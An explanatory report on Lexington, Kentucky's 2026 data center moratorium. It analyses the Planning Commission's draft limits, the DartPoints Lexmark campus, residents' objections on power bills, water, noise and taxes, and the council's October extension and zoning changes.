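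The meaning of "24-hour" is also unclear. Snyder wrote of a "24-hour noise limit", which sounds like a ceiling that applies at every moment. Czar wrote of limiting noise "over a 24-hour period", which could be a daily average. An average normally allows short bursts of noise, but 30 decibels is so low that averaging would make little difference. A half-hour generator test that produced 60 decibels at the measuring point would raise the daily average to 43, even with silence for the rest of the day, so a single routine test could break the rule unless generators were exempt.

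Read literally, the limit could ban nearly every data center with outdoor cooling equipment, including ones that neighbors could not hear over traffic. A nighttime limit of 45 decibels, or a rule against raising background noise by more than a few decibels, would be easier to measure and still address the hum, though a low-pitched hum needs separate attention because the dBA scale gives low frequencies less weight.

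### Cooling, stormwater and closure

The ban on evaporative cooling is meant to save drinking water. Compliance is fairly easy to check, since cooling towers appear on building plans and a large increase in water use would appear on the utility's bills. Inspectors would need to look at the whole system, though, because some companies call a system "closed-loop" when only the pipes inside the building are, and a tower outside still evaporates water to remove the heat.

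Cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity and more fans, especially in hot weather, so the water rule makes the limits on power and noise harder to meet. That trade-off may be worthwhile in a county worried about its water, but the Commission adopted all three limits on the same evening and had little time to check whether one building could meet all three.

The stormwater plan deals with rain running off roofs and pavement, which can cause flooding and carry spilled diesel fuel into streams or groundwater. The plan could help protect the Royal Springs Aquifer, since commissioners had learned in April that the city had no written protections for it. Officials could check drainage calculations before construction and inspect drains and fuel tanks afterward.

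A decommissioning plan sets out what happens when a data center closes, including who removes the generators, batteries and fuel. It is hard to enforce against a company that has gone bankrupt or sold the property, so local governments often require, before construction, a bond or other financial guarantee that pays for the cleanup if the owner does not.

### Applying the August draft to the Lexmark campus

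The former Lexmark data center would exceed at least two of the new limits if DartPoints carried out its original plans. Its 81,000 square feet of existing data center space is about twice the 40,000-square-foot maximum. The June draft would already have banned it as a major data center, but the Commission's lower size limit reduced the share of that space the company could keep from about 62% to 49%.

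The company's long-term plan also exceeds the cap, whether the correct figure is 50 megawatts, which is twice the cap, or 70, which is nearly three times. Running constantly at 70 megawatts would use about 613,000 megawatt-hours a year, 394,000 more than the cap allows. The first phase, at 20 to 30 megawatts, could be under or over the cap. DartPoints could probably run a 25-megawatt data center in half of the existing space, but it could not expand beyond that.

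The setback would be difficult to meet. A square 29.5-acre property is about 1,130 feet on each side. Even if the data center were in the middle, there could be no homes, schools, daycares or clinics for more than 900 feet beyond the property line in every direction, which is unlikely in a developed part of north Lexington. The site would also have to be in a B-4 or I-1 zone, and the company would need a conditional use permit.

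The cooling rule would be the easiest for DartPoints to meet, since the company already planned a closed-loop system. The noise rule would be harder to meet because the campus is on New Circle Road, a busy ring road where traffic alone would be louder than 30 decibels.

### DartPoints' response

DartPoints played down its plans as the vote approached. In a release on July 29, the company said it wanted to "update" the building and make improvements that would reduce noise and limit water use. At the hearing the next day, its lawyer, Jon Woodall, said it would only renovate the existing facility, Czar reported. In an announcement two months earlier, the company had advertised the site's "long-term expansion potential to 70 MW".

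A company can renovate a building without enlarging it and still expand its operations by installing equipment that uses several times as much electricity. That increase is what matters for the power grid. Woodall described the construction accurately but left out the change that most concerned the Commission.

Woodall asked for a limit on capacity to keep out hyperscale operators, which was in DartPoints' interest as long as the limit was high enough. A 70-megawatt cap would have left the company's plans intact and excluded the 100-megawatt sites at the bottom of EPRI's range for large data centers. The Commission agreed to a cap but set it at 25 megawatts, which also excluded much of what DartPoints had planned.

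### The draft goes to the council

The Planning Commission's recommendation was due to reach the council on August 18, after the summer recess. The council could adopt, change or postpone it, and had no set date for a decision. As of late August, the Commission's limits on size, power, noise and distance had not changed, according to Snyder's *Lexington council to hold another public hearing on data centers amid moratorium* (2026).

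The city's Division of Planning was scheduled to give a presentation on data centers to the council's General Government & Planning Committee on September 8. The council also called a special meeting for 5:30 p.m. on October 6 to hear from residents again, and the city took comments online in the meantime. The moratorium was due to end 25 days after that meeting. By then, the council would have to settle the noise limit and any other changes and give the ordinance two readings, or extend the moratorium.

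## June to October 2026: what residents objected to and what the evidence shows

The October 6 hearing was Lexington's third large public meeting on data centers in four months. Residents had packed the Lyric Theatre for a city forum on June 15 and the Planning Commission's hearing on July 30. Opponents dominated all three meetings but disagreed on what the council should do. Some wanted a permanent ban, some wanted strict rules, and others mainly wanted the city to take more time.

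### Bans, strict rules and more time

At the Lyric, one speaker asked people to raise their hands if they opposed all data center construction in Lexington, and the crowd applauded and cheered, LEX 18 reported. Noah Cornett, who leads the local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, called opposition to data centers a "truly bipartisan issue". "Simply regulating use to be less painful or less dangerous is not sufficient," Cornett said, according to WEKU. A total ban would go further than the planners' drafts, which allowed small data centers with special approval. It would also keep out shared facilities where a hospital or regional bank rents a few server racks.

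Council member Emma Curtis sounded close to that position in June, saying, "I hope Lexington can be known as a community that kills data centers," according to WUKY's *Lexington community pushes back against data center developments* (2026). By July 30, Curtis was asking the Planning Commission for stricter guidelines. The two aims overlap because a council can set limits so tight that almost no project could meet them.

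The Kentucky Resources Council argued for written rules. Ashley Wilmes, who presented the group's model ordinance at the forum, said data centers rarely fit existing codes, which can leave a community with few ways to impose requirements such as setbacks. Lexington had this problem because its old entry for data processing centers did not require a special approval, which would have let the city attach conditions. The model ordinance would fix that, but no local ordinance can control who pays for new power plants, because the state sets electric rates.

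Many speakers on July 30 asked the city to slow down, Czar reported. "We don't have to be at the forefront of destruction," said Julia Gordain, who thought the city had too little information to act. Don Ament, a longtime resident, complained of a "60-day rush job", according to WEKU. A longer moratorium appealed both to supporters of a ban, who could treat it as the next best thing, and to supporters of regulation, who could use the time to write better rules.

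On October 6, people who could not fit into the council chambers watched from an overflow area while speakers lined up (James, 2026, *Lexington on track to extend data center moratorium*). *After packed public hearing, Lexington council to consider extending data center moratorium* (Snyder, 2026) also describes a full house. The Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government reported "dozens of speakers", and James described the opposition as strong. The one-year extension that followed gave residents more time but did not settle whether to ban data centers or regulate them strictly.

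### Support for data centers

WUKY reported that nobody at the Lyric spoke in favor of data centers. On July 30, DartPoints' lawyer, Jon Woodall, defended the company's plans for the Lexmark site, but he also argued for a limit on capacity.

Curtis had received no calls or emails from constituents who wanted data centers. James Brown, who represents the whole county on the council, had received no supportive messages either, but was keeping an open mind. He had recently visited a community that had hosted data centers for years, and people there described benefits that were "mostly revenue-related".

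Supporters were also scarce elsewhere in Kentucky. At a state listening session in Frankfort on October 1, Martin Rivers told lawmakers he was "probably the only person that's pro data center" who would speak (Amman, 2026, *Listening Session in Frankfort allows Kentuckians to voice concerns about data centers*). At a city council hearing in Charlotte, North Carolina, on a moratorium there, some speakers argued that data centers were becoming essential infrastructure, WSOC-TV reported.

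None of this measures opinion across the county. People who feel strongly are more likely to attend a hearing or write to a council member than residents who mildly favor a project or don't care. The city's online forum has the same weakness. The city also ran an online survey, but by November 5 it had closed the survey and posted no results on its data center page.

A random poll would be better evidence of public opinion, but coverage of the June and July meetings cited none for Lexington or Kentucky. In a September 2025 national poll by the news outlet Heatmap, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. Opinion may have changed since, and Lexington may differ from the country. Still, the result suggests that the public was less united than the near unanimity at the hearings implied.

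### Mid-sized and hyperscale sites

Residents often described the effects of hyperscale data centers, but the only known project in Lexington was the renovation of a mid-sized one. The table compares the 25-megawatt cap in the August draft, DartPoints' announced long-term plan of 70 megawatts, and a 300-megawatt hyperscale project proposed in Charlotte.

| | 25 megawatts | 70 megawatts | 300 megawatts |
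|---|---|---|---|
| Homes using the same electricity | 20,000 | 56,000 | 240,000 |
| Cost of enough new gas-fired capacity | $55 million | $154 million | $660 million |
| Water for evaporative cooling, per day | 285,000 gallons | 800,000 gallons | 3.4 million gallons |
| Diesel for a 24-hour power failure | 42,000 gallons | 118,000 gallons | 504,000 gallons |

These rough estimates are for sites running constantly at full load. They are based on $2,200 per kilowatt for a new gas plant, 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour (a common industry average for evaporative cooling) and 70 gallons of diesel per megawatt-hour. A Charlotte resident said the 300-megawatt project would use enough energy for a city of 750,000 people, according to WSOC-TV. At 2.5 people per home, the table's figure comes to about 600,000 people, so the resident's estimate was somewhat high.

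A renovation can still greatly increase electricity use. In a June presentation, the City of Charlotte (2026) listed a 12-megawatt data center of 165,000 square feet and a 3-megawatt one of up to 40,000, both about 75 watts per square foot. At that density, the 81,000 square feet of existing data center space at the Lexmark site would use about 6 megawatts. DartPoints' long-term plan was for more than ten times that estimate. WEKU described a smaller increase, from between 20 and 30 megawatts to 70.

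### Electricity bills

Residents at the Lyric worried that data centers would raise their utility bills. Most of the cost of an electric system is in its power plants and lines, which a utility pays off over decades. The cost of serving a large new customer can reach other customers as follows:

1. The new customer asks for power. If the utility lacks spare capacity, it builds a plant or buys power from someone else, and it may also have to strengthen transmission lines that everyone shares.
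2. State regulators review the spending. If they approve it, the utility can recover the cost from its customers, plus a profit on the money it invested.
3. Regulators divide the utility's total costs among groups such as households, shops and factories, largely according to how much power each group uses when demand is highest.
4. The new customer pays its share through its own bills. If it opens late, uses less power than it requested or closes early, the utility still has to pay for the plant, and it can ask regulators to raise other customers' rates.

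Kentucky Utilities also adjusts its bills for changes in the price of fuel, so if new demand forces it to run more expensive plants, all its customers pay part of the difference.

Kentucky Utilities has already begun spending on expected growth. In October 2025, state regulators approved two 645-megawatt gas-fired units for the company and its sister utility, LG&E. The companies justified the units largely by the demand they expected from data centers. If those data centers never open, other customers could have to pay for capacity they don't need.

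The size of the risk depends on the size of the data center. Suppose a 70-megawatt data center requires $154 million of new generating capacity, which costs 10% of that a year to pay for, or about $15 million. If the data center uses only half the power it requested and pays only half the cost, the shortfall is just under $8 million a year. Kentucky Utilities and LG&E together serve about a million electric customers, so an even split would cost each of them about $8 a year. Under the same assumptions, a 1,000-megawatt campus would cost each customer about $110 a year.

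This example leaves out transmission and fuel, and regulators would not split the cost evenly. But it shows why the objection is much stronger against a hyperscale campus than against the Lexmark site, where a substation already exists. However, several mid-sized projects could add up to the same risk, since fifteen 70-megawatt sites would use slightly more power than one 1,000-megawatt campus.

A large new customer can also lower other people's bills if the utility has spare capacity, because it helps pay for plants and lines that already exist. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. This is good evidence that growth doesn't always raise rates, but it is weaker evidence about the next few years, because utilities that have used up their spare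 capacity now have to build more.

Virginia has more experience with data centers than any other state. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, the research agency of Virginia's legislature, found that data centers were paying the full cost of their service at the time, but that their growth would probably raise costs for everyone. By 2040, a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month, before inflation. Those amounts do not apply to Lexington, because Virginia's data centers use many times more power than anything proposed there, but Kentucky Utilities' customers could face the same kind of increase if the company built for rapid growth.

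Some alarming national figures do not apply directly to Lexington. The independent monitor of PJM, the power market that covers Virginia and parts of twelve other states, attributed $9.3 billion of one year's capacity costs to data centers. Kentucky Utilities does not belong to PJM and mostly relies on its own plants, so those costs were not passed directly to its customers.

### Kentucky Utilities' rate for very large customers

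In its 2025 rate case, Kentucky Utilities proposed a separate rate, called Extremely High Load Factor service, for very large customers with steady demand. To qualify, a new customer would need a contract for at least 100 megavolt-amperes of electrical capacity, or roughly 95 to 100 megawatts for a typical data center. Its load factor, which is its average use divided by its peak use, would also have to exceed 85%. Data centers often reach that level because their computers run day and night.

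The rate was meant to keep other customers from paying for power plants that a data center had asked for and then not used. A customer on this rate would sign a 15-year contract and pay for at least 80% of the capacity it reserved. A company that reserved 200 megawatts and used only 100 would therefore pay demand charges on 160.

Neither a 50-megawatt nor a 70-megawatt site would reach that threshold. DartPoints would pay an ordinary industrial rate at the Lexmark campus unless it signed a special contract. The 25-megawatt cap in Lexington's August draft is about a quarter of the threshold, so no data center that complied with the draft would have to accept the 15-year commitment. The special rate would protect Lexington residents from the cost of hyperscale projects elsewhere in Kentucky Utilities' territory, but not from the smaller risk of a local site. The utility could reduce that risk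 by negotiating minimum payments with smaller data centers.

Governor Andy Beshear vowed to stop any data center that could pass costs on to ratepayers, but urged Kentuckians to consider the tax revenue, according to WUKY's *Lexington opens online portal to gather residents' opinions on data centers* (2026). Some state lawmakers also said that ratepayers should not pay for new power plants that serve data centers, PBS reported. But in 2026 the legislature failed to pass a bill to make that protection law.

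Beshear's promise would be hard to keep. The governor appoints the Public Service Commission but does not set electric rates, and local governments control zoning. Taken literally, the promise would also rule out almost any large project, because any customer that needs a new power plant could leave other customers paying part of the cost. A requirement that data centers guarantee payment for the capacity they reserve would be easier to apply.

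### Water and waste heat

After the June forum, WUKY published an unsourced list of concerns, including a claim that large data centers need up to 5 million gallons of water a day. At 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, a site would have to run constantly at about 440 megawatts to use that much. The figure is therefore plausible for a hyperscale campus with evaporative cooling, but it is more than six times what the Lexmark site would use under DartPoints' long-term plan, even with the same kind of cooling.

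A 70-megawatt site with evaporative cooling would use about as much water as 2,700 homes, assuming each home uses 300 gallons a day. Kentucky American Water's treatment plants can produce roughly 85 million gallons a day, so the site would take less than 1% of their capacity. This demand would matter most during a summer drought, when cooling towers and lawns both need more water. Most data centers in Virginia use no more water than a large office building, according to the Virginia commission, though a few use far more.

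The closed-loop system that DartPoints planned would need much less water. Liquid absorbs heat from the computers and flows through sealed pipes to outdoor radiators, where fans cool it before it returns. The company fills the system once and adds small amounts later.

However, radiators cannot cool the liquid below the temperature of the outside air, while evaporation can. If the computers need colder liquid on a hot day, the site has to run chillers, which work like large refrigerators and add to its electricity use. Wilmes also told the forum that closed-loop systems use more energy. How much more depends on the equipment. Many new AI chips can use fairly warm liquid, so a company that pipes it directly to the chips may need its chillers for only part of the year.

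Suppose that closed-loop cooling adds 10% to a data center's electricity use. A 25-megawatt site would then need another 2.5 megawatts, enough for about 2,000 homes. A coal plant with cooling towers evaporates about 2.6 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, so the extra electricity would use 0.26 liters at the power plant for every 1.8 liters saved at the data center. About 85% of the water saving would remain, which is probably worth the extra electricity for Lexington.

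WUKY's list also included PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals found in some cooling fluids and fire suppressants. Most direct-to-chip cooling systems use water mixed with glycol, which is not a PFAS chemical, but chiller refrigerants and fire suppression gases may contain PFAS. A data center's size makes little difference to this concern. The city could require any applicant to list the chemicals it would keep on site and explain how it would contain a leak.

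Wilmes also raised the problem of waste heat. If the Lexmark campus used 70 megawatts, it would release almost 590 watts per square meter across its 29.5 acres, about three times the year-round average for sunlight on the same land. At 25 megawatts, the two would be roughly equal. Warm air rises and mixes quickly, so the effect should be much smaller a few blocks away, but residents right beside the radiators could notice it on still summer nights. Closed-loop cooling makes this more likely because it releases the heat as warm air instead of water vapor.

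### Noise, backup generators and fire

Noise is one of the objections that best fits a renovated mid-sized site, because loudness does not grow in proportion to a data center's size. With the same equipment and at the same distance, a 70-megawatt site would be only about 4.5 decibels louder than a 25-megawatt one. A 300-megawatt site would use twelve times as much power as the 25-megawatt one but would be about 11 decibels louder, which people hear as roughly twice as loud. A small data center close to homes can therefore bother people more than a very large one a mile away.

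The Virginia commission found that the constant hum of some data centers disturbed nearby residents, although the noise was generally too quiet to damage hearing. Walls and windows block low-pitched sound less effectively than higher-pitched sound. On New Circle Road, traffic would cover some of the noise during the day but less at night, when traffic thins out and the fans keep running.

DartPoints said its improvements would reduce noise. Newer fans and chillers are often quieter than older ones, but a site that expanded from 20 or 30 megawatts to 70 would need more of them. A noise study based on the full planned load would show whether the site would be quieter for neighbors.

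Backup generators are loud and emit nitrogen oxides and fine soot, but they run much less often than cooling fans. Federal rules let companies run emergency generators for up to 100 hours a year for maintenance and testing, with no limit during emergencies. A 25-megawatt site would need at least nine 3-megawatt generators, and a 70-megawatt site would need at least 24, plus spares. The city could limit the disturbance by requiring companies to test generators one at a time on weekday afternoons. It could also require modern exhaust controls, which remove about 90% of the nitrogen oxides that older designs release.

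Stored diesel may be the larger local risk. A 70-megawatt site would need about 118,000 gallons for a one-day power failure. A spill could threaten the Royal Springs Aquifer, because the limestone in that part of the county has cracks and channels that can carry pollution quickly. Double-walled tanks and leak alarms reduce the danger, but officials would need to check where a spill could flow before approving the tanks.

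At the June forum, officials also questioned whether the fire department had the training, equipment and water to handle an emergency at a massive data center. In September 2025, a fire that started in lithium-ion batteries at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, burned for most of a day and shut down hundreds of public services. These batteries are common in data centers of every size, so the fire department would have reason to inspect a renovated Lexmark site as well as a hyperscale one.

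### Jobs and tax revenue

"AI and data centers aren't creating jobs," Katie Mullen told the Planning Commission on July 30. Mayor Linda Gorton had made a similar but narrower point in June. The evidence mostly supports them on permanent jobs at data centers. According to the Virginia commission, a typical 250,000-square-foot data center in Virginia employs about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors. At that rate, the existing data center space at the Lexmark site would support about 16 jobs, and the entire campus about 70. A site with unusually dense equipment might need a few more technicians.

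Construction employs many more people for a short time. The Virginia commission found that about 1,500 workers may be on site at the peak of a typical data center's construction. A renovation would need fewer, because the building already exists.

Such small staffs bring Lexington little revenue from its 2.25% wage tax. Fifty workers earning $90,000 each would pay about $101,000 a year in total. An office or factory on the same land could employ several hundred people and bring in much more from this tax.

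Property tax is the better argument for data centers. Kentucky's local governments and school districts can tax business equipment as well as land and buildings, and servers are expensive. At 80 cents per $100 of value, close to what Fayette County's schools have charged in recent years, $100 million of taxable servers would bring the schools $800,000 in the first year. The net gain would be smaller because Kentucky's school funding formula deducts 30 cents per $100 of taxable property from the state's payment to the district, which would fall by about $300,000.

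A 25-megawatt data center full of AI chips could hold several hundred million dollars' worth of equipment, so the schools might gain a few million dollars a year. But servers lose value quickly, and the revenue would fall unless DartPoints' customers kept replacing them. It would also depend on what those customers installed, which neither the company nor the city could know in advance. The state's sales tax exemption would not directly reduce Lexington's revenue, because Kentucky has no local sales tax.

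According to the Virginia commission, data centers provided from less than 1% to 31% of local government revenue in the parts of Virginia with the most established data center industries. Brown's point about revenue is sound, but the largest gains go to places with dozens of data centers. One mid-sized site would help Lexington's schools but wouldn't change the county's finances much. Most of the money would go to people across the county, while the noise would affect those living nearby.

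### Horse farms and bourbon

Daniel Morgan told the June forum that poorly managed wastewater would hurt horses and bourbon, the two things Kentucky is best known for. The concern makes most sense for evaporative cooling. As water evaporates from a cooling tower, it leaves minerals behind, and operators add chemicals to prevent corrosion and bacterial growth. They regularly drain and replace some of this water. If the drained water went into a stream without proper treatment, it could harm animals or a distillery's water supply.

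A data center inside the city would normally send its wastewater to the public sewer, where the utility can limit what it accepts. A closed-loop cooling system produces very little wastewater in normal use, although workers have to collect the coolant when they drain the system. The larger risks to groundwater at the Lexmark site would be diesel leaks and pavement runoff, which many other businesses also produce.

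Distilleries depend on clean water, but one data center with closed-loop cooling would use little water and discharge little waste. Morgan's objection would be stronger against a large data center campus that used evaporative cooling and drew from the same river or aquifer as a distillery.

Noise is another concern for horse farms. Horses can hear higher-pitched sounds than people can, up to about 33,000 hertz, but are less sensitive to very low ones. They might therefore notice a whine from fans or electrical equipment more than the deep hum that bothers people. Horses get used to many steady sounds, but a generator starting suddenly could startle a horse being ridden. There is little direct evidence on horses living next to data centers, so it is uncertain how far apart the two should be.

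Noise from the Lexmark campus is far more of a concern for neighboring households than for horse farms. The risk to horses would be greater at an industrial park on the edge of the farmland, such as Blue Sky, where the consultants had proposed a 1,000-foot buffer. A hyperscale developer would be more likely to look for land there, because a large campus needs hundreds of acres.

### Objections to AI

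Some residents objected to what the computers would be used for, which better cooling or quieter fans would not change. Mullen said that AI and data centers were "extracting our resources, our land, our ideas, our art, our hard work" and sending the profits to the top.

Curtis had made a related argument on June 2, before the city learned of the DartPoints purchase, at a council committee meeting about an AI policy for the city government that Curtis had sponsored. The Lexington Times' *Off-Beat* (2026) reported that Curtis expressed "profound concerns about A.I.", including its environmental effects, the threat to data security and the way "a handful of billionaires and corporations" had forced it into daily life.

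These objections apply to a data center of any size if it runs AI. But keeping one out of Lexington would do little to reduce AI use, because developers can build elsewhere and residents can still use the services. If many communities refused data centers, the effect could be larger because the centers would be slower and more expensive to build, but developers could also move to places with weaker rules or dirtier power.

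A ban aimed only at AI would be difficult to apply to a company like DartPoints, which rents space to many customers. A hospital might use the same rack for patient records in the morning and for an AI system that reads X-rays in the afternoon. City inspectors can measure a building's noise and its power and water use, but they cannot tell from the outside what its computers are doing.

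## October 2026: the hearing, the one-year extension and the zoning votes

At the start of October, the moratorium had a month left, and the council had not adopted any of the rules that the moratorium was meant to allow time for. If the moratorium had lapsed on October 31, DartPoints or any other company with suitably zoned land could have applied for permits under the old ordinance on Monday, November 2.

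The council could have given the Planning Commission's August draft a first reading on October 8 and a second on October 22, the dates it used for other data center measures, so a lack of time doesn't fully explain why it extended the moratorium.

### The October 6 meeting

By late August, the council had set a date for its special meeting, according to WUKY's *Date set for Lexington data center public meeting* (2026). State law did not require the council to hold a hearing because the Planning Commission had already held one in July. On the eve of the meeting, the council was still weighing which kinds of data centers to allow in the county, according to James's *Concerns about data centers?* (2026).

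The meeting began on a Tuesday at 5:30 p.m. in the government center on East Main Street. The council chambers filled, and the rest of the crowd watched from an area outside. Dozens of people spoke, most of them against data centers. Planning director Jim Duncan told LEX 18 of the July hearing, "We don't usually see this many young people." He added that the speakers there were worried about the whole community and, unlike most opponents of development, did not live next door to the project.

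The council voted the same night. James had published a report on the votes by 11:08 p.m., so members had at most five and a half hours to hear the speakers, debate and decide. They had probably settled on the main choices beforehand. According to the Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government, they voted unanimously to do three things:

1. extend the moratorium for a year;
2. advance a change to the zoning text that would delete "computer and data processing centers" from the principal uses allowed in several zones;
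3. refer a separate proposal to the Planning Commission, calling for a data center zone.

None of these votes was final. Snyder reported that the extension would have its first reading that Thursday, October 8.

### Two readings in one night

Lexington's council normally reads a measure at two meetings and takes the final vote after the second reading. The time between meetings lets residents learn what the council is about to pass and members find mistakes. This gap matters more than the reading itself, because clerks in most cities read only the title or a summary aloud.

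On October 8, the council voted to suspend this rule, gave the extension its second reading and passed it 11 to 0. The council had also suspended the rule in June, but residents had much more warning this time because it had held a public hearing and voted on the extension two days earlier.

Snyder (2026), in *Lexington city council fast-tracks action to prohibit data center development*, noted that related measures were still awaiting final approval later in the month. The council could have waited to pass the extension too, since a second reading on October 22 would still have come nine days before the moratorium lapsed. Acting early avoided the risk that a canceled meeting or postponed vote would leave a gap in the moratorium. It also left time to override a veto, although Mayor Linda Gorton had supported the original moratorium and had no obvious reason to oppose a longer one.

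LEX 18's *Lexington Urban County Council unanimously extends data center moratorium for one year* (2026) also gives the count as 11 to 0. The council has fifteen members, so four did not vote. The eleven votes were more than the nine needed to override a veto.

Sources disagree on whether the extension was an ordinance or a resolution. Snyder called it an ordinance, but the Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government lists both it and the June moratorium as resolutions. The two-reading requirement applied either way, since the council also had to suspend its rules for the June resolution. A developer might argue in court that a resolution cannot suspend rights that the zoning ordinance grants, because a city generally needs an ordinance to change an ordinance.

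### What changed besides the date

The extension appears to have changed only the end date. The June resolution stopped officials from processing rezoning requests for data centers, reviewing development plans for them and issuing the permits they needed to operate. The city says the extended moratorium pauses the same three things.

Czar described the extension as preventing officials from "approving zoning changes". The June text also barred them from accepting a rezoning request if its preliminary plan showed a data center. Czar was probably summarizing, since the city describes the vote as extending the moratorium already in place. If the October text did cover only approvals, a company could file a request during the moratorium and have it waiting when the moratorium ended.

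The extension kept the moratorium's wording and added 365 days to the original 144, for a total of almost 17 months. The June resolution covered permits "necessary to the operation of data centers", with no exception for centers already running. A business that needed a permit to replace a failing generator or cooling unit might have managed to wait until October 2026, but waiting another year would be much harder. Officials could decide that such repairs fall outside the moratorium, but the wording does not clearly allow it.

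Officials also have to decide what counts as a data center. The zoning ordinance had no definition in June, and the council did not adopt the one in the Planning Commission's draft. The city's public page defines a data center as "the physical infrastructure that houses computer systems that store and process information". That definition is there to help residents and has no legal force. The city needs a narrower one for its ordinance, because this one would include a law firm's server closet.

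The council can still change the zoning ordinance during the moratorium. For example, the city's new data center zone could become law in the summer of 2027, but companies would then have to wait until October 31 to apply unless the council lifted the moratorium early.

### The October 22 votes

Czar reported that both remaining measures received their second readings on October 22 and that the council approved them unanimously. Only the removal of the old entry changed what the zoning ordinance allowed. The other measure gave the Planning Commission an assignment, though Czar called both measures ordinances.

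Czar put the number of affected zones at six. The city's summary refers to "multiple zones" without naming them. They are probably mostly office, business and industrial zones, since planning staff had compared the older data processing centers to professional offices, and DartPoints had described the Lexmark campus as already zoned for a data center.

The change blocks data centers countywide only if its list of zones includes every one that had the old entry. If the council missed one, a company could apply there when the moratorium ended. Some zoning codes also define one zone's uses by reference to another's. For example, a code might allow everything in a heavy industrial zone that is allowed in a light industrial one, so deleting an entry from the light industrial zone removes it from both.

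The assignment to the Planning Commission calls for a zone that would apply only to data centers. Creating the zone would not put any land in it, because each property would need a separate rezoning.

### What would happen after the moratorium

Suppose the moratorium ends on October 31, 2027, and the city has not finished the new zone. The next day, a company asks to build a 30,000-square-foot, 10-megawatt data center on land zoned for light industry. Officials could now accept the application, but they would almost certainly have to reject the project, assuming the October ordinance removed the old entry from every zone that had it. The company's options would be as follows:

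1. **Build under the existing zoning.** The ordinance would no longer list data centers as a principal use, and it prohibits uses it does not list.
2. **Ask for a conditional use permit.** The Board of Adjustment can approve only the conditional uses that the ordinance lists for a zone. The August draft would have added small data centers to that list in two zones, but the council did not adopt it.
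3. **Ask for a variance.** A variance can relax a rule on matters such as height or setbacks. Kentucky law does not let a board use one to permit a prohibited use.
4. **Ask to rezone the land.** No existing zone would allow the project, so rezoning would not help until the data center zone existed.
5. **Propose its own text amendment.** Anyone may do this, but the Planning Commission would have six months to consider the proposal, and the council would have the final vote.

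Because the deletion has no end date, a new data center would generally be barred even after the moratorium ended. Before October 22, a delay in writing the rules would eventually have helped developers, because the old zoning would have come back into force. A delay now keeps developers out, so the city is under less pressure to meet its own deadline.

The table compares the rules that would apply without a moratorium.

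| | Old ordinance | August draft | After October 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center up to 40,000 square feet | Principal use in several zones | Conditional use in B-4 and I-1 | Prohibited |
| Larger data center | Principal use in several zones | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Server room serving an office | Accessory use | Allowed up to a set size in some zones | Accessory use, with no set size |

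The current rule is stricter on small data centers than either version of the countywide draft. The council may not have intended a permanent ban, since it asked for a new zone at the same time, but the rule is close to a ban on them until that zone exists.

The main weakness is that the ordinance allows "substantially similar" uses. A telephone exchange would be a better comparison than an office, if the relevant zone allows exchanges, because it also houses electronic equipment with cooling and backup power. The company could add that planning staff had called the old entry outdated, and that removing outdated wording is different from banning a use.

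The city could answer, with good reason, that it had just deleted the entry covering such facilities and asked for a separate zone for them. Letting them back in as something similar to an office would make the deletion pointless. A court would probably agree about a large data center, but a small, quiet one would be a closer case. The council could have avoided the argument by adding a sentence that prohibited data centers in all existing zones.

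If the Lexmark campus is in one of the six zones, the change undercuts DartPoints' claim that the campus was "fully zoned for data center use". The company may still have some right to continue the property's earlier use, depending on state law and how long the data center had stood idle.

### What happened to the August draft

The council adopted only one idea from the August draft, deleting the old entry, which had been part of the countywide proposal since June. It probably took the deletion from the draft the Commission had sent it, because state law requires a Commission recommendation before the council can change the zoning text, and there was no time for a new one between October 6 and October 22.

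The draft's limits on size, electricity, noise and distance did not become law, nor did its definitions or server room exemption. The city's account of the October votes does not mention a vote to reject them. The draft remains on the city's list of documents, and the Planning Commission could reuse any of it. But Snyder described the October measures as a "restart" of the city's approach to data centers, and a separate zone differs from the draft's approach.

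The one-year extension was a change of plan. In June, council member Liz Sheehan said the moratorium would "give us time to finish our process" and expected to finish within a couple of months, The Lexington Times reported. The process produced a draft on schedule, and the council was due to receive it on August 18, seven weeks before the October hearing.

The city's account does not include individual members' reasons for starting again, only that the council, city staff and the Planning Commission will keep exploring zoning changes during the moratorium. Earlier statements suggest some reasons. Emma Curtis promised in July to seek a longer moratorium if strong rules were not in place by the end of October. In June, she said that constituents "don't want these types of data centers in Fayette County", according to a Kentucky Lantern story on News From The States. The August draft would have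 banned the largest data centers but allowed others of up to 25 megawatts.

The Planning Commission had also given the council reason to doubt the draft. Its members complained that they had too little time, and they added most of the numerical limits at the end of a long meeting. Commissioner Frank Penn said that night that the council could change the rules or "kick it on down the road", Snyder reported. If the council had adopted the draft, it would have had to defend details such as a 30-decibel noise limit that inspectors could rarely enforce.

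The council may also have wanted more control over individual projects. Under the August draft, an appointed board would normally have decided whether to allow a small data center, based on conditions in the ordinance. With a separate zone, a company would usually need a rezoning, which gives the council a say on each site. That would suit council members, who had learned about the Lexmark sale at the same time as the public. But the council would still need eight votes to override the Planning Commission's recommendation on a rezoning.

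The votes were unanimous, but members may still have disagreed about what the final rules should be. The extension and the deletion together kept data centers out, so a member who wanted none at all could support both. So could a member who was open to a few small ones and expected the new zone to allow them. Members will have to settle any disagreement when the Planning Commission sends the zone back for a vote.

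## After October 2026: writing a data center zone, and the legal limits on the city

When the Lexmark sale became public, a neighbor texted State Representative Adam Moore to ask why the project wasn't "going through some type of public zoning meetings", LEX 18 reported. DartPoints said the land already had the right zoning, which would make such meetings unnecessary. The data center zone that the council requested in October would require a public rezoning for every new data center.

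### Rezoning instead of a conditional use permit

Planners call this a floating zone because the ordinance defines it, but it appears on the map only after a company chooses a site and the city agrees to rezone it.

| | Conditional use, as in the August draft | Data center zone |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Usually the Board of Adjustment | The council, after a Planning Commission recommendation |
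| Main test | Whether the project meets conditions in the ordinance | Whether the rezoning agrees with the Comprehensive Plan |
| Possible sites | B-4 and I-1 land | Any land the council agrees to rezone |
| What the company gets | A permit for one described use | New zoning for the land |

Lexington can combine the two approaches. The zone's text could include the August draft's limits on size, power and distance, and the council would then decide whether a project that met them belonged on a particular site. The city can also attach conditions to a rezoning, such as a ban on certain uses of the property.

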